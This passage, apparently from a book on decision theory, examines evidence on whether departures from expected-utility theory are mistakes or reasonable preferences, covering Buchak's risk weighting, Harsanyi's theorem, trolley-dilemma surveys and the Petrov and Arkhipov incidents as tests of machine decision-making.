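In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one axiom at a time. People revised towards the axiom more than towards its opposite for only two of the six. One was transitivity. The other requires someone who picks one of three options to pick it again when one of the other two is removed. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for this second axiom, with a smaller effect. Bayle and colleagues found no such effect for independence. They suggest that rules about mixtures of gambles are hard to follow, so people may not recognise a violation even when they are looking at it. If so, leaving an Allais choice unchanged is not good evidence that someone has considered and rejected the axiom.

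In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) argued that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favoured the axioms, because any sensible rule looks attractive next to an absurd opposite and only people who had accepted a rule could reconsider it. In their own experiment, they left out the opposites and let all 237 participants revise everything. They also lined up the gambles so that people could see what each option would have paid in the same circumstances. Average acceptance of the axioms fell to 61%. Among the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional and the rest were mistakes. A violation counted as intentional if the person did not endorse the axiom at the end and still broke it after the chance to revise.

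Herweg and colleagues chose gambles for which avoiding regret gives people a reason to break the axioms, so we can't infer from the 70% how often violations are intentional in general. They also count a violation as intentional if the person rejected the axiom at the start and then clicked through the revision screens without thinking. But their experiment does show how much the answer depends on the design. Nielsen and Rehbeck found that most violations of transitivity looked like mistakes, whereas Herweg and colleagues found more intentional violations of it than mistaken ones.

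### Prospect theory without risk

The economist Ryan Oprea looked for a different sign of error in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024). His participants valued gambles described as sets of boxes containing money. Each gamble paid the contents of one box chosen at random. They also valued "mirrors", which looked the same but paid the average of all the boxes for certain. If 10 of 100 boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, the gamble is a 10% chance of $25 and the mirror pays $2.50.

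A mirror pays a gamble's average payoff for certain, so attitudes to risk shouldn't affect its value. But participants tended to overvalue mirrors of gambles with a small chance of a gain and undervalue mirrors of gambles with a large chance, often as strongly as they did with the gambles themselves. The people who did this most with mirrors also tended to do it most with gambles. Oprea concluded that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from the difficulty of valuing something complicated, not from preferences about risk.

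In a 2025 comment, Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and colleagues replied that many participants had misunderstood the task. Among those who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the typical valuation of a mirror was close to what it paid, while valuations of gambles still followed prospect theory's pattern. This is a serious objection, because someone who mistakes a mirror for a gamble will give a valuation that reflects her attitude to risk. Oprea's results are good evidence that complexity can produce these patterns in people who are confused, but weaker evidence that it does so in people who understand what they are choosing.

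### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends the Allais choices as rational. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that an agent making a choice needs utilities, probabilities and a judgement about how much weight to give the better possibilities relative to the worse ones.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but is reluctant to risk the cup she is sure of. A concave utility function captures only the first drinker's reason for preferring the single cup.

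Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, separates these two reasons for caution. We first list a gamble's outcomes from worst to best. The agent is sure of getting at least the worst outcome, so we start with its utility. For each better outcome, we take the gain in utility over the one before, multiply it by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well, and add the result:

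REU = U(o₁) + r(P(o₂ or better)) × [U(o₂) − U(o₁)] + r(P(o₃ or better)) × [U(o₃) − U(o₂)] + …

If r(p) = p, this equals ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent has a convex r, such as r(p) = p², which gives a probability of 0.5 a weight of 0.25. If each cup of coffee adds 1 to the second drinker's utility, the coin toss is worth 0 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 to her, and the certain cup is worth 1.

To apply this function to Allais's choices, let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2.

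| Option | Expected utility | Risk-weighted expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| B: 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| C: 11% chance of $1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
| D: 10% chance of $5 million | 0.20 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.0200 |

The risk-weighted agent chooses A and D, as most people do. Choosing B over A, or D over C, lowers the chance of winning something by one percentage point. That drop reduces the weight by 0.0199 when the chance goes from 100% to 99%, but by only 0.0021 when it goes from 11% to 10%. With this r, the agent makes the same choices whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99.

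Buchak's theory also avoids an awkward result that the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, however large the prize is. An agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally turns down the small bet, which is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50, but accepts the larger one if the prize exceeds $3,000.

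Buchak's weighting resembles that of cumulative prospect theory, but her agent has no reference point, so rewording a gain as a loss doesn't change the agent's choice. Her theory therefore gives a rationale for the Allais choices, but not for everything in prospect theory.

### Refusing free information

The main reply to Buchak is that her agent can refuse free information or do badly in a series of choices. Savage showed that free information never lowers a maximiser's expected utility, since they can always ignore it. In his example, a shopper unsure about the quality of some grapes does best to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. If he can taste a few before deciding, his expected utility rises to about 1.26. Savage recognised that a sick man might reasonably not want to know whether his illness is fatal, but there the news itself does harm.

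Buchak's agent can refuse news that does no such harm. Suppose she has to choose between A and B in the ticket lottery, with the same utilities as before, and someone offers to tell her first whether the winning ticket is among the first 11. If it is, she will choose ten chances in eleven of $5 million, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, over a certain $1 million, worth 1. If it isn't, she gets $1 million whichever she chooses. Accepting the news therefore amounts to choosing B, which she values at 0.9901 before hearing it. She prefers to refuse the news because she can then choose A, which she values at 1.

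Here she also does badly over a series of choices. If she can't avoid the news, she first wants to keep the certain million and later wants to gamble it. She would pay a small amount beforehand to stop herself from switching, which an expected-utility maximiser would never need to do.

Buchak accepts that her agent will sometimes refuse free information, but denies that this is irrational. Evidence can lead people to a worse result than they would have had without it. Here the news introduces a 1% chance of ending up with nothing, and someone who cares especially about the worst outcome has a reason not to listen. An agent facing a series of choices can foresee that she will want to switch, and can plan for it. Buchak doesn't think that what the agent loses by doing so makes her attitude to risk irrational. Edward McClennen proposed that the agent instead adopt the best plan at the start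 and stick to it. She can then listen to the news and keep the million anyway.

McClennen's solution prevents the loss, but only because the agent stops following Buchak's formula once the news has arrived. Buchak's answer avoids this, but the agent then pays to protect herself against her own later choices. Neither problem proves that the Allais choices are irrational. Both result from caring about a gamble as a whole, and a person who values a guarantee highly enough may be willing to accept them.

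### When calculation is not worth it

A choice can also fall short of the theory because the person can't work out the best option in time, which makes it neither a correctable slip nor a considered preference. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who will win £100 if she can name the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. Her best option is to say "181 and 457", which follows from arithmetic she already knows. But she can't do the calculation that quickly, and reflecting on the axioms wouldn't help.

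The economist Herbert Simon called decision-making under such limits bounded rationality. Suppose a rule of thumb finds the better of two options 80% of the time, while a careful calculation finds it 90% of the time. If the better option is worth 10 and the other nothing, the rule gives 8 on average and the calculation 9. But if the calculation takes time worth 2, its net value is 7, and the rule is better.

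A rule of thumb can do better than calculation even when calculating takes no time or effort, because the calculation needs estimates that may be wrong. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 methods of choosing an investment portfolio with the simple rule of dividing the money equally. Across seven datasets, none of the methods was consistently better than the rule. For a portfolio of 25 assets, they estimated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of past returns to beat the rule.

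Bounded rationality may also explain some of the preference for known odds in Ellsberg's urns. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that betting on known odds saves people the work of forming a probability from incomplete evidence. Bounded rationality is a less convincing defence of the Allais choices, because they involve only three prizes and participants in the revision experiments had time to reconsider them. Those choices may still come from a habit that works well elsewhere, but they would be mistakes in this case.

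### What would count against the theory in a machine

If people's departures from expected-utility theory are mistakes, they are no objection to using the theory in a machine. The machine would choose as people would after noticing the inconsistency in their own choices.

Bounded rationality is an objection only to making a machine calculate the expected utility of every option. Designers can still use expected utility to decide which shortcuts the machine should take. Some systems calculate more precisely when more is at stake. Designers also have less reason to copy human rules of thumb for a machine that can calculate faster than a person.

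Only the view that departures are reasonable counts against the theory as a standard for what the machine should choose. If Buchak is right, a machine that manages the second coffee drinker's savings by maximising expected utility will take risks that the drinker has good reason to refuse, even if it knows her utilities and the probabilities exactly. But Buchak's remedy is another formula, which keeps a fixed utility function and adds a fixed function for risk, so it does not support the complaint that a machine with a formula would be too rigid.

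Designers would also have to decide whether to apply the risk function to each decision separately or to all of them together. An agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally turns down a single even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. But a package of 1,000 independent bets of this kind is worth about $3,100 to this agent, because large losses become unlikely. A machine that made decisions for thousands of customers and weighed each bet separately would refuse every one, even though by its own standard it should accept the package.

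The revision experiments don't settle which view of the Allais choices is right, and the answer may differ from person to person. A machine can't infer from someone's choice of A and D whether she made a mistake or cares especially about the worst outcome. Even if she were known to have made a mistake, the choices wouldn't show whether to change A to B or D to C. The machine could show her both answers together and ask, but her reply might depend on how they were presented.

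## Whether human moral judgement is utilitarian

People can also fail to be "utilitarian" in the moral sense if they refuse to decide moral questions by adding up everyone's welfare. The choices Allais studied are not evidence of this, because they concern one person's money. Psychologists have tested for it by asking people about imagined emergencies in which someone can save several people by killing one.

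### Three ways to stop a boxcar

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website for *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*. Each visitor decided what a man in blue should do in three cases where a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless he acts.

| Case | What the man can do | Average share in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | Divert the boxcar to a side track, where it will kill one person | 81% |
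| Loop | Divert it to a side track that leads back to the five, where one person's body will stop it | 72% |
| Footbridge | Push a large person off a bridge into its path, which will slow it down | 51% |

In all three cases, one person dies and five live if the man acts, so someone who counted only lives would give the same answer each time. In the average country, at least 30% of participants must have accepted the sacrifice in Switch and rejected it in Footbridge. The usual explanation is that in Footbridge the man uses force on the victim and the death is the means of saving the five, whereas in Switch the death is a side effect.

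The order of the three cases was the same in every country. The percentages are less reliable, because people chose to visit the site. Of the roughly 20,000 who answered questions about themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college.

Approval of the sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the three cases. Earlier studies had found that people have less trust in someone who endorses such sacrifices. Awad and colleagues suggest that losing trust does more harm where friends are hard to replace, so people there may avoid expressing the view or even holding it. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, said in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link.

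### Harm and impartiality

Someone who would push the large person is not necessarily a utilitarian. Utilitarianism also requires giving a stranger's welfare the same weight as one's own or one's child's, and none of the three cases tests that. In *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) built a questionnaire to measure this impartiality separately from the willingness to harm some people to save more. They began with 94 statements, revised them with the help of 11 moral philosophers, tested 77 on 960 people online, and kept nine. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether one may torture an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it.

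If ordinary people had a general utilitarian outlook, those who accepted the statements about impartial beneficence would also tend to accept the ones about instrumental harm. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.04 in the first sample and 0.14 in a second sample of 282 people. People with more empathy tended to score higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm, while people with more psychopathic traits tended to score higher on instrumental harm.

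The average overall score was about 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 5% of the first sample and 4% of the second scored 5 or more.

The correlation between the two scores was 0.75 among 81 academics and graduate students in moral philosophy. The researchers deliberately recruited from groups that lean towards utilitarianism and groups that lean against it, which probably raised the correlation. Still, the contrast suggests that the two attitudes go together mainly in people who have adopted or rejected utilitarianism as a whole.

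### From imagined dilemmas to conduct

The boxcar cases are good evidence that people's judgements depend on more than the number of deaths, because the same people answered all three and the numbers were the same in each. They are weaker evidence about what anyone would do on a real bridge, because the website asked what the man in blue should do, and people do not always do what they think is right. Awad and colleagues acknowledge a continuing debate about how far such dilemmas reflect real life.

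A real bystander would also be unsure whether pushing someone would work. If the push has probability p of saving the five, it saves 5p lives on average and kills one person, so even a utilitarian should refuse when p is below 0.2. Some participants may have doubted the stated outcome, as participants in experiments on gambles may doubt the stated odds. But a utilitarian would have to doubt it severely to refuse for that reason.

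An answer to one dilemma also reveals little about a person's other moral views. Kahane and colleagues cite research in which people who approved of sacrificing one to save several were no more willing than others to approve of lying for the greater good. In other studies, approval rose when the sacrifice served the participant's own interests, and people favoured compatriots over foreigners and family over strangers. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review of this research, reports no reliable link between answers to such dilemmas and impartial concern. Kahane and colleagues did find a modest correlation of 0.21 in their second sample, after finding none in earlier work.

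Charitable giving is a more direct test of impartiality. Kahane and colleagues report that the median British donor gave £168 a year, when the median salary was about £27,000. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money, pledge at least a tenth of their income. A tenth of the median salary would be £2,700, about 16 times the median donation. Most people therefore do not live as utilitarians, though some may believe they ought to give more.

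### Harsanyi's theorem

None of this bears directly on expected-utility theory, but the economist John Harsanyi found a connection between that theory and utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, presented a theorem about how a society should rank its options, based on three conditions:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility.
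2. Society's ranking satisfies them too.
3. If everyone finds A at least as good as B, so does society, and if someone also prefers A, society prefers A.

For a fixed population of n people, it follows that society ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of individual utilities,

W(o) = a₁ × U₁(o) + a₂ × U₂(o) + … + aₙ × Uₙ(o)

where every weight a is positive, and ranks gambles by the expected value of W.

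An example shows why other formulas fail. Ann and Ben have inherited a house.

| Option | Ann's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the house | 1 | 0 |
| Ben gets the house | 0 | 1 |
| They share it | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| They toss a coin for it | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose society dislikes inequality and ranks sharing above either person getting the whole house. The axioms require society to value the coin toss at the average of its utilities for Ann getting the house and Ben getting it. Both are lower than its utility for sharing, so it must prefer sharing to the toss. But Ann and Ben both prefer the toss, so society's preference violates the third condition. A weighted sum of their utilities avoids this conflict. With equal weights, sharing scores 0.8 and the toss scores 1.

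Critics have questioned the second condition. With equal weights, the coin toss is exactly as good for society as giving Ann the house outright. The parent with one theatre ticket and two children would disagree, because a toss treats both children fairly. Mongin and Pivato (2018) instead emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to Savage's framework, in which people form their own probabilities.

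Suppose Ann and Ben each value having the house at 1, sharing it at 0.6 and not having it at 0. A bet would give Ann the house if it rains tomorrow and Ben the house if it doesn't. Ann is 90% sure it will rain and Ben is 90% sure it won't, so each values the bet at 0.9 and prefers it to sharing. If society gives their utilities equal weight, the bet is worth 1 in total, whatever the probability of rain, and sharing is worth 1.2. Society therefore prefers sharing even though Ann and Ben both prefer the bet, but they prefer it only because they disagree about the chance of rain.

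Harsanyi's theorem implies that if a machine serving many people maximises expected utility and never goes against a preference they all share, it must act as though it were adding up their utilities. The theorem would not apply to a machine whose utility, like Bob's, depended only on corn fritters, because it could maximise expected utility and still go against a preference that everyone shares.

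### Whether the utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi thought his theorem justified utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that the theorem concerns utilities inferred from choices between gambles, and that these may not measure welfare. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, calls Sen's view of the theorem the dominant one.

Suppose that we can measure welfare directly, and that everyone is cautious about it, so that each person's utility is the square root of her welfare. One policy gives Ann a welfare of 0 and Ben 100, and another gives both 36. Total welfare is 100 under the first policy and 72 under the second, so a utilitarian chooses the first. Total utility is 0 + 10 = 10 under the first and 6 + 6 = 12 under the second, so the second is better by Harsanyi's formula with equal weights. Adding utilities here favours the worse-off, which utilitarianism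 does not do.

Harsanyi replied that Sen would have us add up utilities exactly as a utilitarian does while refusing to call them welfare, which he described as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point but defends him anyway. In her view, the early utilitarians had not settled how to measure the difference between one level of welfare and another. Harsanyi proposed a definite measure, so the dispute is about what the word "welfare" means.

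Greaves's defence works only if no other measure of welfare was already in use. The example of the two coffee drinkers, from the discussion of Buchak's theory, suggests another measure. We can understand the claim that a second cup would do someone as much good as the first, even though she refuses to gamble one cup for an even chance of two. Greaves can reply that this is only one of several things "welfare" might mean, but one such meaning is enough for Sen's question to make sense.

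Following a hint from Sen, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start with a utilitarian ranking of outcomes that involve no risk. They then assume that this ranking can be extended to gambles without breaking Harsanyi's conditions. If it can, anyone who obeys the conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare. This restores much of Harsanyi's conclusion, but it depends heavily on the assumption about gambles.

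The weights are a further obstacle, because utilitarianism counts everyone equally. Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* points out that the theorem cannot separate a person's weight from her utilities. If we multiply all of Ann's utilities by ten and divide her weight by ten, society's ranking stays the same. Her preferences fit both scales equally well, so we cannot tell from them whether society counts her equally with Ben.

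Someone applying the formula also has to decide which preferences to add up. If Ann wants Ben to be happy, adding her utility to his counts his happiness twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sen's suggestion that a person has three rankings: one for narrow self-interest, one that includes sympathy for others, and one for commitments that may go against both. Using only the first ranking would avoid double counting but leave out much of what people care about.

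### Writing a moral rule into a utility function

A utility function can assign negative value to breaking a moral rule, as it did for the woman who had promised to help a friend move house. Suppose someone assigns −1 to each death and another −6 to pushing a person to his death. In Switch and Loop, acting scores −1 and doing nothing scores −5, so they divert the boxcar. In Footbridge, pushing scores −7 and doing nothing scores −5, so they refuse to push. These choices satisfy the axioms, and they match the answers of the 30% or more who accepted one sacrifice and rejected the other.

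With these numbers she would push someone to save eight people. Many people who reject utilitarianism also accept exceptions to moral rules when obeying them would be catastrophic. Kahane and colleagues left statements about lying and promises out of their final scale partly because few people think lying or breaking a promise is always wrong. A large but finite penalty for breaking a rule therefore fits much of ordinary morality better than an absolute ban. The continuity axiom also makes an absolute ban hard to represent.

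It is harder to write a rule that forbids a violation even when that violation would prevent several others. If a machine's utility function assigns −100 to each lie, the machine's choices depend on which lies the function counts.

| Lies that count | Lie once to prevent three lies by other people? | Lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone's | Yes (−100 against −300) | Yes (−100 against −200) |
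| The machine's own | No (−100 against 0) | Yes (−100 against −200) |
| The machine's own, today | No (−100 against 0) | No (−100 against 0) |

Only the last version obeys the rule in both cases, and it has to refer to who is acting and when. This has two drawbacks. Two copies of the machine no longer share a goal, since neither one's utility function penalises the other's lies. And because "today" refers to a different day each morning, the machine in effect gets a new utility function every day. On Monday it would accept $10 for agreeing to tell a lie on Tuesday, because Monday's utility function doesn't penalise Tuesday's lies. On Tuesday, if a dollar is worth one unit of utility, it would pay $50 to get out of the agreement. It ends up $40 poorer than if it had turned down the offer, and it tells no lie either way.

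A designer could instead keep the rule against false statements out of the utility function, by removing forbidden acts from the machine's options and letting it maximise over the rest. But the machine will seldom be certain whether a statement is false, so the designer has to set a limit on the probability of falsehood. Suppose the machine may say anything with less than a 5% chance of being false. It may then make two independent statements separately if each has a 4% chance of being false. But it may not make both in one message, because the chance that at least one is false is 7.8%. Whether the machine obeys the rule therefore depends on whether someone counts the two statements as one act or two.

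### Whether optimising software is utilitarian

In *Digital Humanism* (2022), the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the film theorist Nathalie Weidenfeld argue that optimising software is unfit for moral decisions. They say an engineer can adjust only the values and probabilities in such a system, and the rest is calculation. They call the result "Digital Utilitarianism".

Some critics object that utilitarianism ignores what John Rawls called the separateness of persons. I may give up some comfort now for a better life later, because both belong to my life. A benefit to you does not make up for a loss to me in the same way. Doctors must therefore try to save an injured motorcyclist even if his organs could save several other patients, and a judge may not convict an innocent person to deter crime. They extend the objection to every theory that judges acts only by their consequences, whatever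 consequences it values. Promises, requests and the duties of a parent or teacher also give people reasons to act, and in their view no formula can replace the judgement needed to weigh these reasons against one another.

Their own account of utility weakens the inference from optimisation to utilitarianism. They accept that a utility function can represent any preferences that meet the usual conditions, whatever motivates them. A machine judge whose function assigns a very low utility to "I convicted an innocent person" will not convict one for the sake of deterrence. Maximising expected utility does not by itself commit a machine to any moral theory, and the separateness of persons is an objection only to functions that add up welfare across people.

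One example comes from the film *I, Robot*. A robot can rescue either a man or a girl from sinking cars, and it saves the man because his chance of survival is 45% and hers is 11%. The man thinks that any human would have tried to save the girl. An expected-utility maximiser that gave their lives equal weight would also have saved the man, but it would have saved the girl if it gave her life more than about 4.1 times the weight of his (0.45 ÷ 0.11).

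Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld would reject this remedy, because they hold that nobody may weigh one life against another. This is a better argument against expected-utility theory, since an agent that satisfies completeness and continuity has to make such comparisons. But it is hard to apply to risk. Every car journey has a small chance of killing a pedestrian, so if we may not weigh anything against a life, nobody should drive to the cinema. They support using digital technology to make roads safer, so they need to distinguish imposing a small risk on everyone from choosing a victim. Most people also do not seem to share their strict view, since 81% would divert the boxcar in Switch.

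Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also argue that a maximiser cannot face a genuine moral dilemma, because it either finds one option better or is indifferent. They use an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveller called Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting one himself, and the captors will shoot all 20 if he refuses. They think Jim bears some guilt either way. But ranking Jim's options does not settle how he should feel afterwards, and he could maximise expected utility and still have wronged the man he shot.

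Their warning is more convincing for the utility functions that engineers are likely to write, because injuries are easier to measure than fault. In another of their examples, six people step into the road without looking, and a self-driving car can avoid them only by hitting someone on the pavement. A car programmed only to minimise injuries would hit the bystander. It might also steer into the best-protected vehicle nearby, which would give people a reason to buy less safe cars.

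## Unlikely acts by individuals that changed events

Some people have changed history by doing what almost nobody else in their position would have done. Critics of expected-utility theory take these acts as evidence against it, because they think a calculating machine would have done the usual thing.

The argument claims both that nobody could have predicted these acts and that the people who acted were not maximising expected utility. But the acts could have been unpredictable even if the people were maximising, because an observer and the person acting have different information. Suppose 1 officer in 20 would disobey a certain order. An observer who knows only this will expect any particular officer to obey, and will be wrong 5% of the time. The officer bases her decision on what she believes about the situation and how much she cares about each outcome, not on that 5%. If her beliefs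 or values differ from her colleagues', her best option may differ too.

Predictable choices can also violate the theory, as the common answers to Allais's choices do.

### Stanislav Petrov and the missile alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet early-warning system for missile attacks. It was a tense time; the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner only three weeks earlier, according to the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*. In the early hours, Petrov's computers indicated that the United States had launched several missiles.

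Stanislav Petrov's job was to register apparent missile launches and report them to his superiors. Thirty years later, he told the BBC in *Stanislav Petrov* that he had all the data to suggest an attack was under way, and that nobody would have objected if he had reported one. Instead, he treated the alarm as a malfunction. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, a satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for a launch, and the program meant to filter out such reflections had failed. Petrov's superiors questioned and praised him, but later reprimanded him over his paperwork.

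Petrov had some evidence that the alarm was false. He had learned in training that an American attack would involve hundreds of missiles, and neither radar nor telescopes had confirmed the launches. But he could not be certain, and he always insisted that he had relied more on gut feeling than on logic. WGBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) quotes him as saying, "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III." He added that he was prepared to go to prison, and that the people across the ocean were like him and "probably don't want war".

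Petrov's remarks contain a judgement of probability (people who don't want a war are unlikely to start one) and a ranking of outcomes (prison is better than causing a war). An expected-utility maximiser with the same beliefs and values could have made the same decision. This doesn't prove that Petrov was one, particularly as he gave these reasons years afterwards. But his reliance on gut feeling isn't evidence against it either, since a maximiser doesn't have to calculate.

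Petrov's behaviour could be consistent with the theory even if he had simply resolved not to start a war, and would have kept silent however strong the evidence of an attack. If he thought that retaliation would only add to the deaths, he would have expected reporting an attack to do no good if the missiles were real and great harm if they were not. He would then have had no reason to report one, however likely he thought an attack was.

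The story that Petrov saved the world, a claim he apparently never made himself, also assumes that his report would have led to a Soviet launch. The BBC describes retaliation as the protocol, but the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, not to launch on a warning. His superiors might have waited for more evidence.

### What a machine would have made of the alarm

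A simple model shows how much an alarm like Petrov's should change someone's mind. The figures are only illustrative. Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, an attack has a 90% chance of triggering the alarm, and a day without an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

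P(attack given alarm) = (0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) = 0.0089

or slightly under 1%. To see why it is so low, imagine 10 million such days. About 100 of them bring an attack, and the alarm sounds on 90 of those. The other days bring about 10,000 false alarms. Only 90 of roughly 10,090 alarms are therefore real.

The best response also depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let F be the utility lost by reporting an attack when there is none, and M the utility lost by reporting a malfunction when the attack is real. Reporting an attack is better only if 0.0089 × M is greater than 0.9911 × F, so M must be more than 111 times as large as F.

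F could be very large. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, notes that at its peak the Soviet arsenal had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice. Even if the generals would have caught a mistaken report 99 times out of 100, F would still be a hundredth of the harm of an accidental nuclear war. Reporting an attack would then be the better choice only if missing a real one was at least 1.11 times as bad as starting a war by accident. A maximiser with these probabilities would probably have done what Petrov did.

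A machine with a fixed rule to report every alarm would have reported an attack. An expected-utility maximiser would consider the probability that the alarm is false. Critics who call maximisers rigid may be thinking of the fixed-rule machine.

A maximiser with a wrong model could have made the same mistake. The table shows what it would conclude under different assumptions, first from the alarm alone and then from the alarm and the fact that the screen shows only a handful of missiles. The last column assumes that 1 in 50 real attacks would show so few missiles, compared with half of all false alarms.

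| What the machine assumes | Chance of an attack, given the alarm | Given only a handful of missiles as well |
|---|---|---|
| The original figures | 0.9% | 0.04% |
| Attacks are more likely, at 1 in 1,000 a day | 47% | 3.5% |
| False alarms are rarer, at 1 in 10 million a day | 98.9% | 78% |
| A 90% chance that false alarms are that rare, and a 10% chance that they occur on 1 day in 1,000 | 8.2% | 0.4% |

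The machine in the third row calculates a 98.9% probability that the attack is real, and the small number of missiles lowers that figure only slightly. Its arithmetic is correct, but it relies too heavily on the program that was supposed to filter out reflections. Its designers could easily have made this error if they trusted the program. The machine in the fourth row gives the filter nearly as much weight, but allows a 10% chance that it is much worse than its designers think. This reduces the calculated probability of a real attack to 8.2%.

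Petrov could also use facts that nobody had built into the warning system, such as what he had learned about American plans. A machine can use such facts only if its model can represent them. This is another case of Savage's problem of large worlds. It supports the critics' worry, but it applies as much to a machine that follows rules as to one that maximises expected utility.

People may also find it hard to notice that a machine's model is wrong. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that we don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so we can't be certain that it has assessed a situation correctly. Petrov's superiors could at least question him afterwards. Some designers would have the machine defer to a person in such cases, but that person would still need a way to judge whether the machine was right.

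### Vasili Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

A similar story from the Cuban Missile Crisis is harder to use as evidence because the witnesses disagree about what happened. On 27 October 1962, American forces were pursuing the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, who was on board, said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer, helped change the captain's mind.

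The National Security Archive, an independent US collection of declassified documents, calls Orlov's account of the order controversial. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, compared it with the accounts of two other Soviet officers, Leonenko and Mikhailov, and found that all three said Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared while the submarine was submerged, then changed his mind and surfaced. According to Peace News, Arkhipov probably played an important part, because Savitsky needed the consent of two other senior officers to fire.

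Arkhipov described a different danger at a conference in Moscow in 1997. He said the submarine had already surfaced when an American plane's searchlights blinded the people on the bridge. He feared that the captain, Savitsky, might instinctively order an emergency dive, and that nobody would then stop to ask whether the plane was shooting at the submarine or around it. Arkhipov played down his own role and how close Savitsky came to firing the torpedo. The National Security Archive reads his account as implicit confirmation that Savitsky could have used it that night.

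We therefore don't know what Arkhipov believed about the American attack, what he said to Savitsky or how much difference it made. Without knowing his beliefs, we can't say whether his choice maximised expected utility.

The consent rule shows that an act can be unlikely for each person and still fairly likely to be done by someone. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the two officers independently had a 20% chance of refusing to fire. The chance that at least one would refuse is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%. With five such officers, it would be 67%.

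This suggests a better argument against replacing people with machines than the claim that machines calculate. Two officers may see the same situation differently, whereas two copies of one program with the same information will usually agree. If both copies refuse in the same 20% of situations, adding the second leaves the chance of a refusal at 20%. But this is an argument against relying on identical machines of any design, and two maximisers with different models of the world could disagree as usefully as two officers.

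### How one person can tip a crowd

Petrov and Arkhipov held positions in which one decision could have enormous consequences. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) shows how an ordinary member of a crowd can matter as much. In his model, each person either joins a riot or stays out of it. A person joins once the number of others rioting reaches her threshold, the point at which joining becomes better for her than staying out.

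Suppose each of 100 people will riot once a certain number of others are rioting, and these thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and the others follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join because everyone else would need at least two others to be rioting.

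The average threshold is 49.50 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. A newspaper reader would probably think that one crowd was violent and the other peaceful, even though 99 of the 100 people are the same. The person who broke the window did exactly the same thing in both crowds, so someone else made the difference.

Small accidents have the same effect. Suppose each person in the first crowd has a 1% chance of staying at home. If someone is missing, the riot stops growing when it reaches her threshold. It will reach 50 people only if everyone with a threshold from 0 to 49 turns up, and the chance of that is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Even an observer who knew everyone's threshold could not reliably predict the riot's size.

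All of these people could be maximising expected utility. Imagine a citizen who would gain 5 units of utility from joining a protest and lose 50 if the police arrested her. The police can arrest 1,000 people and choose them at random. If n people protest, where n is at least 1,000, her chance of arrest is 1,000/n, and the expected utility of joining is

5 − 50 × 1,000/n

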